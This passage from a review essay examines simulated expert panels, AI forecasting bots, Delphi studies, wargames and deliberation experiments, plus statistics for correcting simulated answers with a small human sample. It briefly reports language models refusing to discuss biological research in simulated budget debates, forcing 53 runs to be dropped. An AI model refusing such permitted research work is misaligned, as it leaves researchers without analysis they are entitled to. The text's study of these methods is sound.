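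Good Judgment's post cites the professionals' large leads in the earlier seasons, but these newer results supersede those. In two contests with different questions and different human forecasters, the best AI systems have now roughly matched top forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

These systems search the news, divide questions into smaller ones and combine forecasts from several language models, but they don't simulate panels of experts. Metaculus' standard prompt for its own bots gives the model the role of a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, with no specialism or outlook. Metaculus also ran two small tests of bots that combined several personalities, and found little or no improvement.

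A bigger panel does not help by itself either. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. In spring, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, compared with −4.51 for the best bot alone. An organiser who wants accuracy should therefore choose a few systems with good records instead of generating hundreds of personas. A panel chosen this way would be unsuitable for representing a profession, because it deliberately leaves out forecasters who differ from the best performers.

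The bots also did relatively well on numerical questions in spring, scoring 3.47, ahead of the professionals, although there were only 21 questions. But FutureEval questions are typically about quantities with a long series of past values, such as Tesla's quarterly vehicle deliveries, and the number of future ransomware gangs has no such record.

Models can also help people forecast. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. People whose assistant offered forecasting advice were 24–28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped. One unusual question affected the results considerably, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers found no consistent sign that the advice made people's forecasts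 more alike, which is encouraging for anyone who wants AI help but also wants to preserve disagreement.

### How accurate the human panels have been

The human panels that a simulation would replace have made large errors about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

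The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, including those on climate technology and weapons. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

A later panel made a similar mistake about biological risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

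Forecasters have even underestimated AI progress in forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 LEAP report in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. By July 2026, several systems' scores were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though that is not the same as beating them. The institute's straight-line projection from October 2025, which pointed to parity in late 2026, was much closer.

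AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best of both have done so every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Some specialists he spoke to doubt that the problem is systematic, and even good forecasters are sometimes surprised. But these surprises give no reason to expect that replacing human forecasters with AI ones would correct the error.

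Experts can underestimate models' test scores and still overestimate the practical consequences, so low score forecasts don't justify raising every risk estimate. In the laboratory trial described earlier, forecasters expected language models to help people far more than the models did.

### Why a good record says little about catastrophe

Suppose one panel puts the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, the median expert's baseline in the biosecurity study. Another panel puts it at 1.5%, the median expert's figure if AI matched the top virologists. If a year passes without such an epidemic, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225. That difference is about a ninetieth of the gap between the best language model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025, so almost any variation in performance on ordinary questions would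 hide it.

Waiting longer hardly helps. Each quiet year favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012, so it would take roughly 250 quiet years for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1. A decision-maker may care a great deal about a fivefold difference in risk, but scoring can't settle it in time.

The tournament's most accurate forecasters on the resolved short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Because accurate forecasters did not cluster around one estimate of AI catastrophe, the tournament gives no reason to prefer a panel's estimate because of its short-term record.

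Habits that earn points on ordinary questions may even mislead forecasters about AI risk. Metaculus' bots are prompted to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions that resolve within months, and it helps explain why the no-change rule did well in the tournament. But a catastrophe would end the status quo, so a forecaster who always bets against one will have an excellent score until one happens.

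Forecasts that are well calibrated across many subjects may still be poorly calibrated on the dangerous ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The analysis found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

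Nobody can score the answer to a conditional question if the condition doesn't come true. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not describe a cause. An epidemic could be more likely in worlds where AI passes a virology test because the AI makes an attack easier, or because all kinds of dangerous technology are advancing quickly in those worlds. A government that wants to know whether restricting access to the AI would reduce the risk needs an estimate of the first effect alone.

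### Questions in between

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, mainly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are scarce. One response is to look for intermediate questions that can be answered within a few years and whose answers would change an estimate of the larger risk.

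The virology test is a good example. In general,

P(epidemic) = P(pass) × P(epidemic if pass) + P(no pass) × P(epidemic if no pass)

where "pass" means that AI matches the best virologists by the specified date. With a total of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% after a pass, the chance of a pass can't have been more than 20%, even if there were no risk at all without one. Medians from a group don't have to fit together exactly, but this agrees with the finding that most members expected the result after 2030. Now that AI has passed, the same experts' figures imply a fivefold increase in the annual risk. No epidemic was necessary to learn that, although the 1.5% itself remains untested.

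An organiser could test a simulated panel for consistency. They would first ask it to estimate the risk with and without some AI capability. They would then tell a fresh copy of the panel, with the same personas, that AI had acquired the capability, and ask for a new estimate. If this differed greatly from the first panel's estimate with the capability, the answers would be inconsistent, whatever the true risk is. Consistent answers could still be wrong, so this test can only rule panels out.

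The best intermediate questions would also draw different forecasts from people who disagree about catastrophe. If worried and unworried researchers give the same probability that a test score will rise, its rise won't favour either side. Some of the tournament's questions that resolve by 2030 may do better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while subject experts gave 9%.

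Researchers could put such questions to human experts and a simulated panel at the same time, keeping the human answers out of the prompt. They should also compare the accuracy of both groups with that of the no-change and trend rules, which the tournament's forecasters struggled to beat. If they recorded each expert's view of AI risk and gave the personas matching views, they could check whether the simulation was accurate and whether personas worried about AI risk made forecasts like those of similarly worried experts.

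For conditional and causal questions, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying a different approach with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to see what would have happened otherwise, which they can't do in the real world. The game is much simpler than society, and forecasting it well would not validate an estimate of AI catastrophe. But it could show whether a forecaster can distinguish what an event causes from what merely follows it, and the test would take a few hours of computing instead of decades of waiting.

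## Simulated groups that look for risks, criticise plans and debate policy

Organisers also use simulated groups to search for risks, to debate policy, and to criticise a plan or look for ways it could cause harm (red-teaming). Nobody can score the results the way they score forecasts. A good list of risks covers the important ones and has few vague or far-fetched entries. In a good debate, participants respond to one another's reasons, because otherwise the organiser could have collected their opinions separately. Simulated groups have produced useful lists of risks, but their debates have mostly lacked real disagreement, and in one test the simulated debate reached the opposite conclusion from a real citizens' panel.

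### Looking for risks with the Futures Wheel

The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method from the 1970s. A group writes the name of a new technology in the middle of a page and asks what would happen if it came into use, then asks the same question about each answer. After about three rounds, the answers usually describe effects on whole institutions or markets.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, ran the method with language models on four uses of AI:

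- a chatbot companion, which is already on sale
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- a "Death App" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers, which so far exists only as a concept

Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, worked through the wheel separately. Each copy's persona was only an attitude to AI, ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. GPT-4.1 mini then sorted the consequences into risks and benefits, and another OpenAI model removed duplicates. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the use, and 27 to 47 distinct risks remained after benefits and duplicates were removed. Fröhling and colleagues ran the wheel 30 times for each use, and the number of new risks levelled off after about 20 runs.

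Giving the personas attitudes had a clear effect. In a pilot without attitudes, more than 90% of the final-round consequences were harms, while the optimistic personas in the main study contributed more benefits. Job titles had much less influence on the cyber panels' estimates, so an organiser who wants a varied list should vary the personas' outlook as well as their profession. This doesn't show that an alarmed persona thinks as a real person with that attitude would.

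For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople worked through the same wheel individually. In each group, 18 people could ask a language model for suggestions and the other 24 could not. Another 170 specialists then rated a selection of the simulated risks, and a further 120 rated the human ones, without knowing whether the risks came from people or the simulation. The raters judged, among other things, whether each risk was systemic, meaning that it could have large effects on markets, public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

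| Who produced the list | Distinct risks per use | Share rated systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Six simulated participants | 27–47 | 93% |
| People with AI suggestions | 13–32 | 43–63% |
| People working alone | 7–20 | 12–43%, and 100% in one group |

The difference in the number of risks found is probably real. If the 24 experts who worked alone were split evenly, six considered each use, the same as the number of simulated participants. These experts found 7 to 17 risks.

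Style may explain much of the gap in systemic risks. The prompt for the final round defined a systemic consequence and asked for one, and nearly all of the 21 published risks for the chatbot contain a word such as "widespread", "societal" or "globally". Laypeople wrote things like "People could die". Raters judging whether a risk is systemic may respond to the vocabulary, so a fairer test would first rewrite both lists in the same style. The specialists also rated the simulated risks as more novel and the human ones as more likely and more severe, but different people rated each list.

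### What each side missed

Seven senior specialists reviewed 85 of the simulated risks in long interviews and found the list broad. One said it included a few risks they had never thought about in that way, and several liked not having to start from a blank page. The specialists judged about three quarters of the simulated risks to be systemic, compared with 93% for the raters.

The specialists rejected some entries because they described risks, such as data breaches, that apply to any AI system, and others because the technology was unlikely to cause them. One specialist, for example, doubted that griefbots could make social cohesion collapse. They also rejected entries that were too vague, concerned only individuals, or described something that might be good.

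The specialists also added 19 risks that the language model had missed. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse, and the report might never reach a school or the police. A griefbot might take over funeral arrangements that families and religious communities have always handled. The Death App might create a grey market in drugs, or a local government might use it to pressure vulnerable people. These 19 risks make up 18% of the combined list of 104, but the true share that the model missed is probably higher, because only a few specialists looked at each use.

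The simulated participants listed no environmental risks and few technical ones. Both specialists who discussed the toy pointed out that widespread use could add to electronic waste. Pilots with GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 also produced almost nothing about the environment, so neither more runs nor a different language model would have produced the missing risks. Asking for environmental risks by name might have. The people missed different kinds of risk, listing no political or economic ones.

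Fröhling and colleagues recommend using language models for breadth and experts for judgment, and their results support this for consumer products. The results are weaker evidence about red-teaming an AI developer's security plan, because the most valuable criticism there may depend on how the company works. They also doubt that language models can find risks nobody has foreseen, since the models recombine what people have already written. Most of the risks identified for the chatbot companion, the most mature of the four products, were already in the literature.

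### A Delphi study with no people in it

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* went further and used GPT-4o mini as both the organiser and every expert. The experts differed only in randomly drawn traits, such as nationality, education and specialism. The researchers wrote the opening questions about the future of generative AI. In each of five rounds, the experts wrote short answers and rated statements from 1 to 5, and the organiser turned the results into new questions. Software then deleted questions that were too similar.

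The main themes were geopolitical tension, economic inequality, regulation and ethics. The simulated experts also raised ideas such as decentralised governance and ethical rules that change over time.

The study shows that a language model can run a complete Delphi exercise without anyone getting tired or dropping out. The researchers ran it three times to check whether the results were stable. But there was no human comparison, so we can't tell which themes the model missed or whether real experts would have given the same weight to those it found. Agreement between the three runs would not help, because the same model is likely to leave out the same things each time. The four main themes would also appear on almost any list about the future of AI.

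The study suggests that the lack of strong opposition between simulated experts is an advantage because it removes the pressure to compromise, but this is true only if the experts still criticise one another's arguments. A simple next step would have been to show the themes to a dozen specialists and count what they added or rejected, as Fröhling and colleagues did.

### Simulated national security experts

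Governments use wargames to test crisis plans. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, play a wargame, then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game. The teams advised the US president during a fictional standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. By the second of two moves, a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese side.

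The teams could choose from 21 actions. For 16 of them, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Surprisingly, the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions. With 48 human teams, however, the comparison could have missed some real differences.

All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically, and after the accident all three models more often chose to increase weapons production. Adding the president's stated priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

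The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions still led to more actions, and generally more aggressive ones. Making every player a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" produced no statistically significant difference in what the teams did.

These models are now far out of date, and a single model wrote the dialogue for the whole team. Lamparth and colleagues expected discussions to improve as models became more capable.

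### Good manners without disagreement

Newer models hold discussions that are better in some ways, but not in the most important one. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 runs in which groups of five language-model agents answered a survey on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the topic for two rounds and then answered the survey again.

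The simulated discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, compared with 2.98 for a real deliberative event. But the members of a simulated group began with much more similar views. The average distance between two members' survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 in the real assemblies. Mixing models from different developers raised the simulated groups' average only to about 9.5. When simulated members seemed to differ, they were usually adding detail to different parts of a shared position.

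Flechtner also used an index that shows whether a group has reasoned its way to a shared understanding, even if its members still disagree about what to do. For each pair of members, it compares their agreement about considerations (values and arguments) with their agreement about policies:

index = 1 − 2 × average of |agreement on considerations − agreement on policies|

Agreement between two people is measured as a correlation between −1 and 1. Two people whose views correlate at 0.8 on considerations but 0.3 on policies get a score of 0. Two people whose views correlate at −0.4 on both get a score of 1, because they disagree about policies as much as they disagree about considerations.

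Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in the real assemblies and by about 0.03 in the simulated groups, even when the prompt explained what good deliberation involves. The gain was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on contested questions, such as a Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner tried better personas, grouping real assembly members by their survey answers and turning each group's values into a persona. The average distance between simulated members rose to 27.7, more than among real people, but discussion still did not improve the index. The simulated members moved closer together on considerations but hardly at all on policy, whereas real members had moved closer more on policy than on considerations. It was as if the simulated members were adjusting their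 reasons to fit conclusions they already held. The pilot was small, but it suggests that giving a simulated panel a wide range of opinions does not guarantee realistic discussion.

### A simulated public that reached the opposite conclusion

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang, Min and colleagues simulated that panel with six language models, including GPT-6 Sol, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). They based 498 agents on real people's answers to the panel's first survey, giving each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party but not their opinion. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

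The table shows the share in favour of finishing the reactors, leaving out the undecided. In the last row, each agent wrote the same number of contributions but never saw anyone else's.

| | At the start | After reading | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Six models, with debate | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |
| Six models, writing alone | 29–89% | 34–63% | 28–49% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority against. All the models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, and replacing the plant's name with a fictional one did not bring the results meaningfully closer to the real panel's.

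The real session lasted three days and included expert presentations and moderators, so a longer simulation might have done better. But most of the simulated panels had the wrong starting opinions.

The agents often switched sides, but mostly not because of one another. On seven other policy questions, 35–50% of agents switched over three rounds of debate. In five of the six models, the final split was almost the same when the agents wrote alone. Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own from its previous turn, 81–93% switched sides. Agents were less likely to switch when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

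These results are a warning for simulated Delphi studies. In the cyber panels, estimates moved closer together after a mediator's summary, but the panellists may not have been learning from each other. An organiser could test this by asking some of them to reconsider without seeing the summary. If their answers changed just as much, the summary did not cause the change.

Reading the transcripts would not have revealed the problem. Two other language models rated the debates on how well participants justified their views, showed respect and responded to others, and groups in which nobody changed sides scored about as well as the rest.

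Simulated debates can still produce arguments worth reading. Jang and colleagues' agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. In Anthis and colleagues' discussions about large groups of AI agents, one proposal was to protect agents that report other agents' misconduct, as the law protects human whistleblowers. Neither study tested whether the arguments match those real people would make.

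### How discussion can narrow ideas

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of language models, usually three copies of the same one, talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The models kept using new words, but soon stopped moving on to new subjects. The researchers call this semantic collapse. They measured it by turning the text from every ten rounds into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating

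distance from the start = 1 − cosine similarity with the first ten rounds

A distance of 0 means that the two passages have the same meaning by this measure. In the last 500 rounds of the long conversations, the average distance was only 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length to a set of model conversations, covered a wider range.

A discussion can lose ideas even if nobody argues against them. Suppose participants build on what they have just read, so that each idea's share of the next round is proportional to the square of its current share. If three ideas start with 60%, 30% and 10% of the discussion, their shares become 78%, 20% and 2% in the next round, then 94%, 6% and almost zero in the round after that.

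Kong and colleagues propose as a possible explanation that something similar happens inside language models, whose output becomes part of their next input. Words that were rare early in a conversation tended to vanish, while common ones survived. In a small Llama model, the parts of the network that retrieve and repeat earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on.

The models' tendency to agree with other participants does not seem to be the main cause. Reducing this tendency by 58% in one model did not stop the collapse, and neither did using versions with weaker safety training. A similar levelling off occurred when a single model talked to itself.

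None of the 13 remedies tested worked reliably, including different personas, mixed groups of models, larger groups and random interruptions every 30 rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the distance between its conversations and their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

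This experiment, which had no task and allowed no new information from outside, differs greatly from a panel that discusses one risk for three rounds. The answers in Flechtner's groups started close together and moved slightly further apart over two rounds. The collapse is most relevant to proposals for simulated groups that explore AI risks for hours without supervision. A safer design collects ideas from separate participants first, as the Futures Wheel study did, and keeps any discussion short. The organiser should also judge a long transcript by the number of distinct ideas in it, since a growing vocabulary can hide repetition.

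### AI as an assistant to a human panel

A language model can also help with a Delphi study in which real people do all the voting. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello (2026) randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels. Both voted on 28 statements about RNA medicines, a group that includes some Covid-19 vaccines. A statement passed if at least 75% agreed with it. Human reviewers rewrote the failed statements for one panel. For the other, an AI system read the panellists' comments, searched a fixed collection of documents and drafted new versions with citations, which two researchers checked. Each panel then voted again.

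| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round one | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed in round two | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Failed statements that revision brought over the threshold | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The AI-assisted panel's total rose by more, mainly because it started with more failed statements. The last row is a fairer comparison and shows almost no difference. The trial is too small to establish that the two methods are equally good, and Nello did no significance tests. Some statements might also have passed a second vote unchanged, and no third panel voted again on the original wording to test this. Nello concludes that the AI system substantially reduces manual work, but the trial did not measure the reviewers' time.

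Removing the part of a statement that people object to can win votes without making the statement better. The reviewers made only four small edits in response to comments on the AI's drafts, and three of these deleted a sentence beginning with "However". According to Nello, the reviewer thought the sentences unnecessary. In a Delphi study on AI risk, such a sentence could contain the minority position. An organiser who uses a language model to redraft statements should therefore keep the original wording and ask the people who rejected it whether the new version answers their objection or just avoids it.

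Even so, this is a much safer use of a language model than simulating the panel, because people can object to a draft that misrepresents their views and vote against it.

### Consent, objections and bargains

Policy debates are partly negotiations, and even an accurate prediction that the people affected would agree is no substitute for their agreement. Suppose a health ministry simulates talks between a nurses' union, a hospital and an AI company, and the simulated union accepts fewer staff on night shifts in return for the right to overrule the AI system. The real union and company have not agreed to anything, so the union's members can still strike and the ministry cannot hold the company to the deal.

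This would be true even if the simulation were accurate. A prediction that the union would accept the deal might also weaken the union's position in the real talks, because the ministry would know how little it needed to offer. The simulated union can't object to this use of its answers or walk out.

People already let others negotiate for them, but union members, for example, choose their negotiators, give them instructions and can replace them. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment could at least brief the AI agents that spoke for them, but some still felt a loss of control, and one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled".

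The organiser's technical choices can also determine who wins. In 5,947 simulated budget debates, Anthis and colleagues measured each persona's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one the persona wanted. Personas had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. These factors are unrelated to the strength of a persona's case or the number of people who share its view. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

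Refusals are another problem for simulated debates on AI risk. Anthis and colleagues had to drop 53 of 6,000 debates because a model refused to discuss biological research. A developer's safety policy could, for example, prevent a model from presenting a stakeholder's views on biological weapons.

How much this matters depends on what the organiser does with the result. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed the researcher Claudio Novelli, who has drawn up rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Novelli accepts such groups for internal brainstorming, but not for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to enter an alliance, or for learning how voters make sense of politics. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies election campaigns, told Karpas she worries about leaders presenting an artificial picture of public opinion as real.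 People might then adjust their views to match a majority that never existed.

Flechtner distinguishes tools that help people reason from participants whose contributions count in their own right. By that standard, a regulator could use a simulated debate to prepare for a public consultation, for instance to find objections to a draft rule and put them to the groups concerned, but could not report on that basis that nurses, developers or the public had been consulted.

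## What statistics allow: correlated errors and correction with a small human panel

Kauk's 3,330 answers about extinction cost about $35, so an organiser who doubts a simulated panel of five can afford to generate thousands more. For statistical reasons, the extra answers add little, but the organiser can use answers from a few real experts to correct some of the errors in the simulated ones.

### Why a thousand simulated experts may be worth two

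Averaging several estimates helps because errors in opposite directions cancel, but simulated experts on one language model tend to err in the same direction.

To put a number on this, let each of *k* estimates have an error with the same variance, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of the errors. The variance of the average is

variance of one estimate × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

which makes the panel as precise as this many independent estimates:

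*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 5 simulated experts | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If panelists' errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, the panel gives no more information than 1/*r* independent estimates, whatever its size. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 simulated experts to 1,000 adds about as much information as a third of one independent estimate.

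An error that all the simulated experts share doesn't shrink when you add more of them. The language models in Kauk's study averaged 10.2% on extinction, while the AI researchers averaged 16.2%. If 5,000 simulated researchers gave answers around 10.2% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the usual formula would give a margin of error of ±0.14 points, but their average would still be 6 points below the real researchers' average.

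Nobody can measure *r*, the correlation between errors, for estimates of AI catastrophe, because that requires knowing the true probability. *r* is probably high among personas on the same language model, since the choice of model changed the cyber estimates more than the choice of persona did. Adding a second model should therefore help more than adding personas. For example, if errors correlate at 0.9 within a model and 0.5 between models, ten personas on one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates, while five on each of two models are equivalent to 1.4.

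Human experts' errors are correlated too, because they read the same papers and follow the same news. If *r* were 0.2 among humans, 100 of them would be only as informative as about five independent estimates of the truth. This limit does not apply when the aim is to report what experts believe. If an organiser draws 100 experts at random, each differs from the profession's average independently of the others, so they provide 100 independent observations of expert opinion. Simulated experts still share the language model's errors about the profession.

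### How many respondents a language model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, found a way to measure this limit. They compare a language model to a call centre staffed by an unknown number of real people, drawn at random from the population. Each query reaches one of them, so after a while further queries only reach the same people again.

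The method for estimating the hidden number uses questions that real people have already answered. For each question, it builds a confidence interval from the first *k* simulated answers. The estimate is the largest *k* at which the intervals still contain the human result on nearly all the questions. Using too few simulated answers makes the intervals too wide to be useful, while using too many narrows them around the wrong value. In one example, 40% of people would say yes but the language model says yes 60% of the time, and the interval excludes 40% from about 18 simulated answers onwards.

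On 385 questions about US public opinion, GPT-4o did best of eight language models, and its answers were about as informative as a survey of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was only as informative as about 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better.

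For yes-or-no questions, a model's worth falls as this measure of error rises:

(human share − simulated share)² / (simulated share × (1 − simulated share))

The denominator penalises homogenisation. If 90% of people hold a view, simulations that put the share at 99% and 81% are both nine points off, but the measure is about 15 times as large for the 99% estimate.

Applying the method to AI risk would require a bank of similar questions with human answers. The 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues are a natural candidate, but having so few questions weakens the guarantee. With the settings Huang and colleagues used, their theorem guarantees that a nominal 95% interval is right at least 88% of the time after calibration on 385 questions, but only 66% after calibration on 24. These are worst cases, and the intervals did much better in their experiments. The harder problem is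 that the new question has to resemble the old ones. A model's record on loss of privacy or misinformation is weak evidence of how well it would represent experts' views on extinction.

### Why a good match on other questions isn't enough

Many researchers compare a simulation's answers with people's on a few questions, find a good match and then use the simulation alone on related questions. Some skip the comparison. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 papers, seven of which had no human data to compare with.

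Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why even a good match between a model's answers and human ones can't justify replacing the humans. They draw on *Large Language Models* by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), which sets out what must hold before such a replacement is valid. One condition is that the training data did not include the kind of question being studied, because otherwise the match on old questions overstates how well the model will match humans on new ones. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so this is hard to check.

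The other condition is that the simulation's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. If safety researchers put some risk at 20% on average and engineers put it at 10%, but their simulated counterparts average 25% and 5%, the simulated gap between the groups is twice the real one. With equal numbers in each group, the overall average is still correct at 15%. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly and still biased the final estimate by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals in that demonstration contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher could rule out such errors only by collecting the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

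A researcher could randomly divide the 24 risks into two halves, use one half to choose the best prompt, and measure that prompt's accuracy on the other. This would give a fair estimate of accuracy across those 24 risks, even if the language model has memorised some of the results, but the estimate wouldn't apply to risks outside the list.

### Correcting the simulation step by step

An organiser can also put up with the errors and correct for them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few real observations. For a panel of experts it works like this:

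1. List the experts that the study should represent, and simulate an answer for each.
2. Draw a few of them at random and ask them the same question.
3. For those few, subtract each simulated answer from the real one and average the differences.
4. Add that average difference to the simulated average for everyone.

Suppose 500 simulated experts give an average estimate of 10%. The organiser interviews 20 of the real experts, who average 15%, while the simulations of those 20 average 9%. The simulations are therefore 6 points too low on average, and adding this to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. This is a point higher than the average of the 20 interviews because the simulations of those 20 averaged a point below the full set, which suggests that the experts interviewed were slightly less worried than the whole group.

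That last adjustment is only worth making in full if the simulation is good at telling worried experts from unworried ones. A weight, λ, controls how much of it to use:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the experts interviewed)

With λ = 0 the simulation has no effect, and λ = 1 gives the four steps above. If the organiser interviews *n* experts and only simulates another *N*, the variance of the estimate is

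(*s*² − 2λ*cst* + λ²*t*²) / *n* + λ²*t*² / *N*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the real answers, *t* is that of the simulated ones, and *c* is the correlation between an expert's answer and the simulation of that expert. When *N* is very large, the last term disappears and the best weight is λ = *cs*/*t*. The variance then becomes

*s*²(1 − *c*²) / *n*

Without a simulation it would be *s*²/*n*, so the *n* experts are now worth *n*/(1 − *c*²).

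The next table applies this to 20 experts whose answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, the same as researchers' answers on extinction in the 2023 survey.

| Correlation *c* | Effective number of experts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | ±10.1 points |
| 0.3 | 22 | ±9.6 |
| 0.5 | 27 | ±8.7 |
| 0.7 | 39 | ±7.2 |
| 0.9 | 105 | ±4.4 |

The choice of weight matters a lot when the correlation is low. If the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones and *c* is 0.3, using λ = 1 makes the estimate from 20 experts only as precise as one from 14 experts alone, so the organiser would do better to ignore the simulation.

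### Why a homogenised panel gains almost nothing

If every simulated expert answers 10%, the simulated average for everyone equals the simulated average for the 20 experts interviewed. The difference between them is zero, so the estimate is just the human average, the same as it would be without the simulation.

Low spread is not the direct cause. Simulated answers that ranged only from 9% to 11% would still be very useful if they put the experts in the right order, because a large λ would stretch them to the right scale. For the same reason, adding artificial spread doesn't help. If an organiser told a random twentieth of the simulated experts to answer 70%, the panel would have a realistic number of alarmed members, but *c* would hardly change unless those members corresponded to the experts who really are alarmed.

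The digital twins of finance executives suggest realistic values for *c*. For executives taking part for the first time, the simulations explained about 10% of the variation in real answers, which would make 20 experts worth 22. With more than three earlier answers in the prompt, they explained 49%, which would make 20 experts worth 39. But an organiser who has those earlier answers can also feed them into an ordinary regression and use its predictions in the same formula, so the language model is only worth adding if it predicts better than the regression.

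### What mixed designs have gained so far

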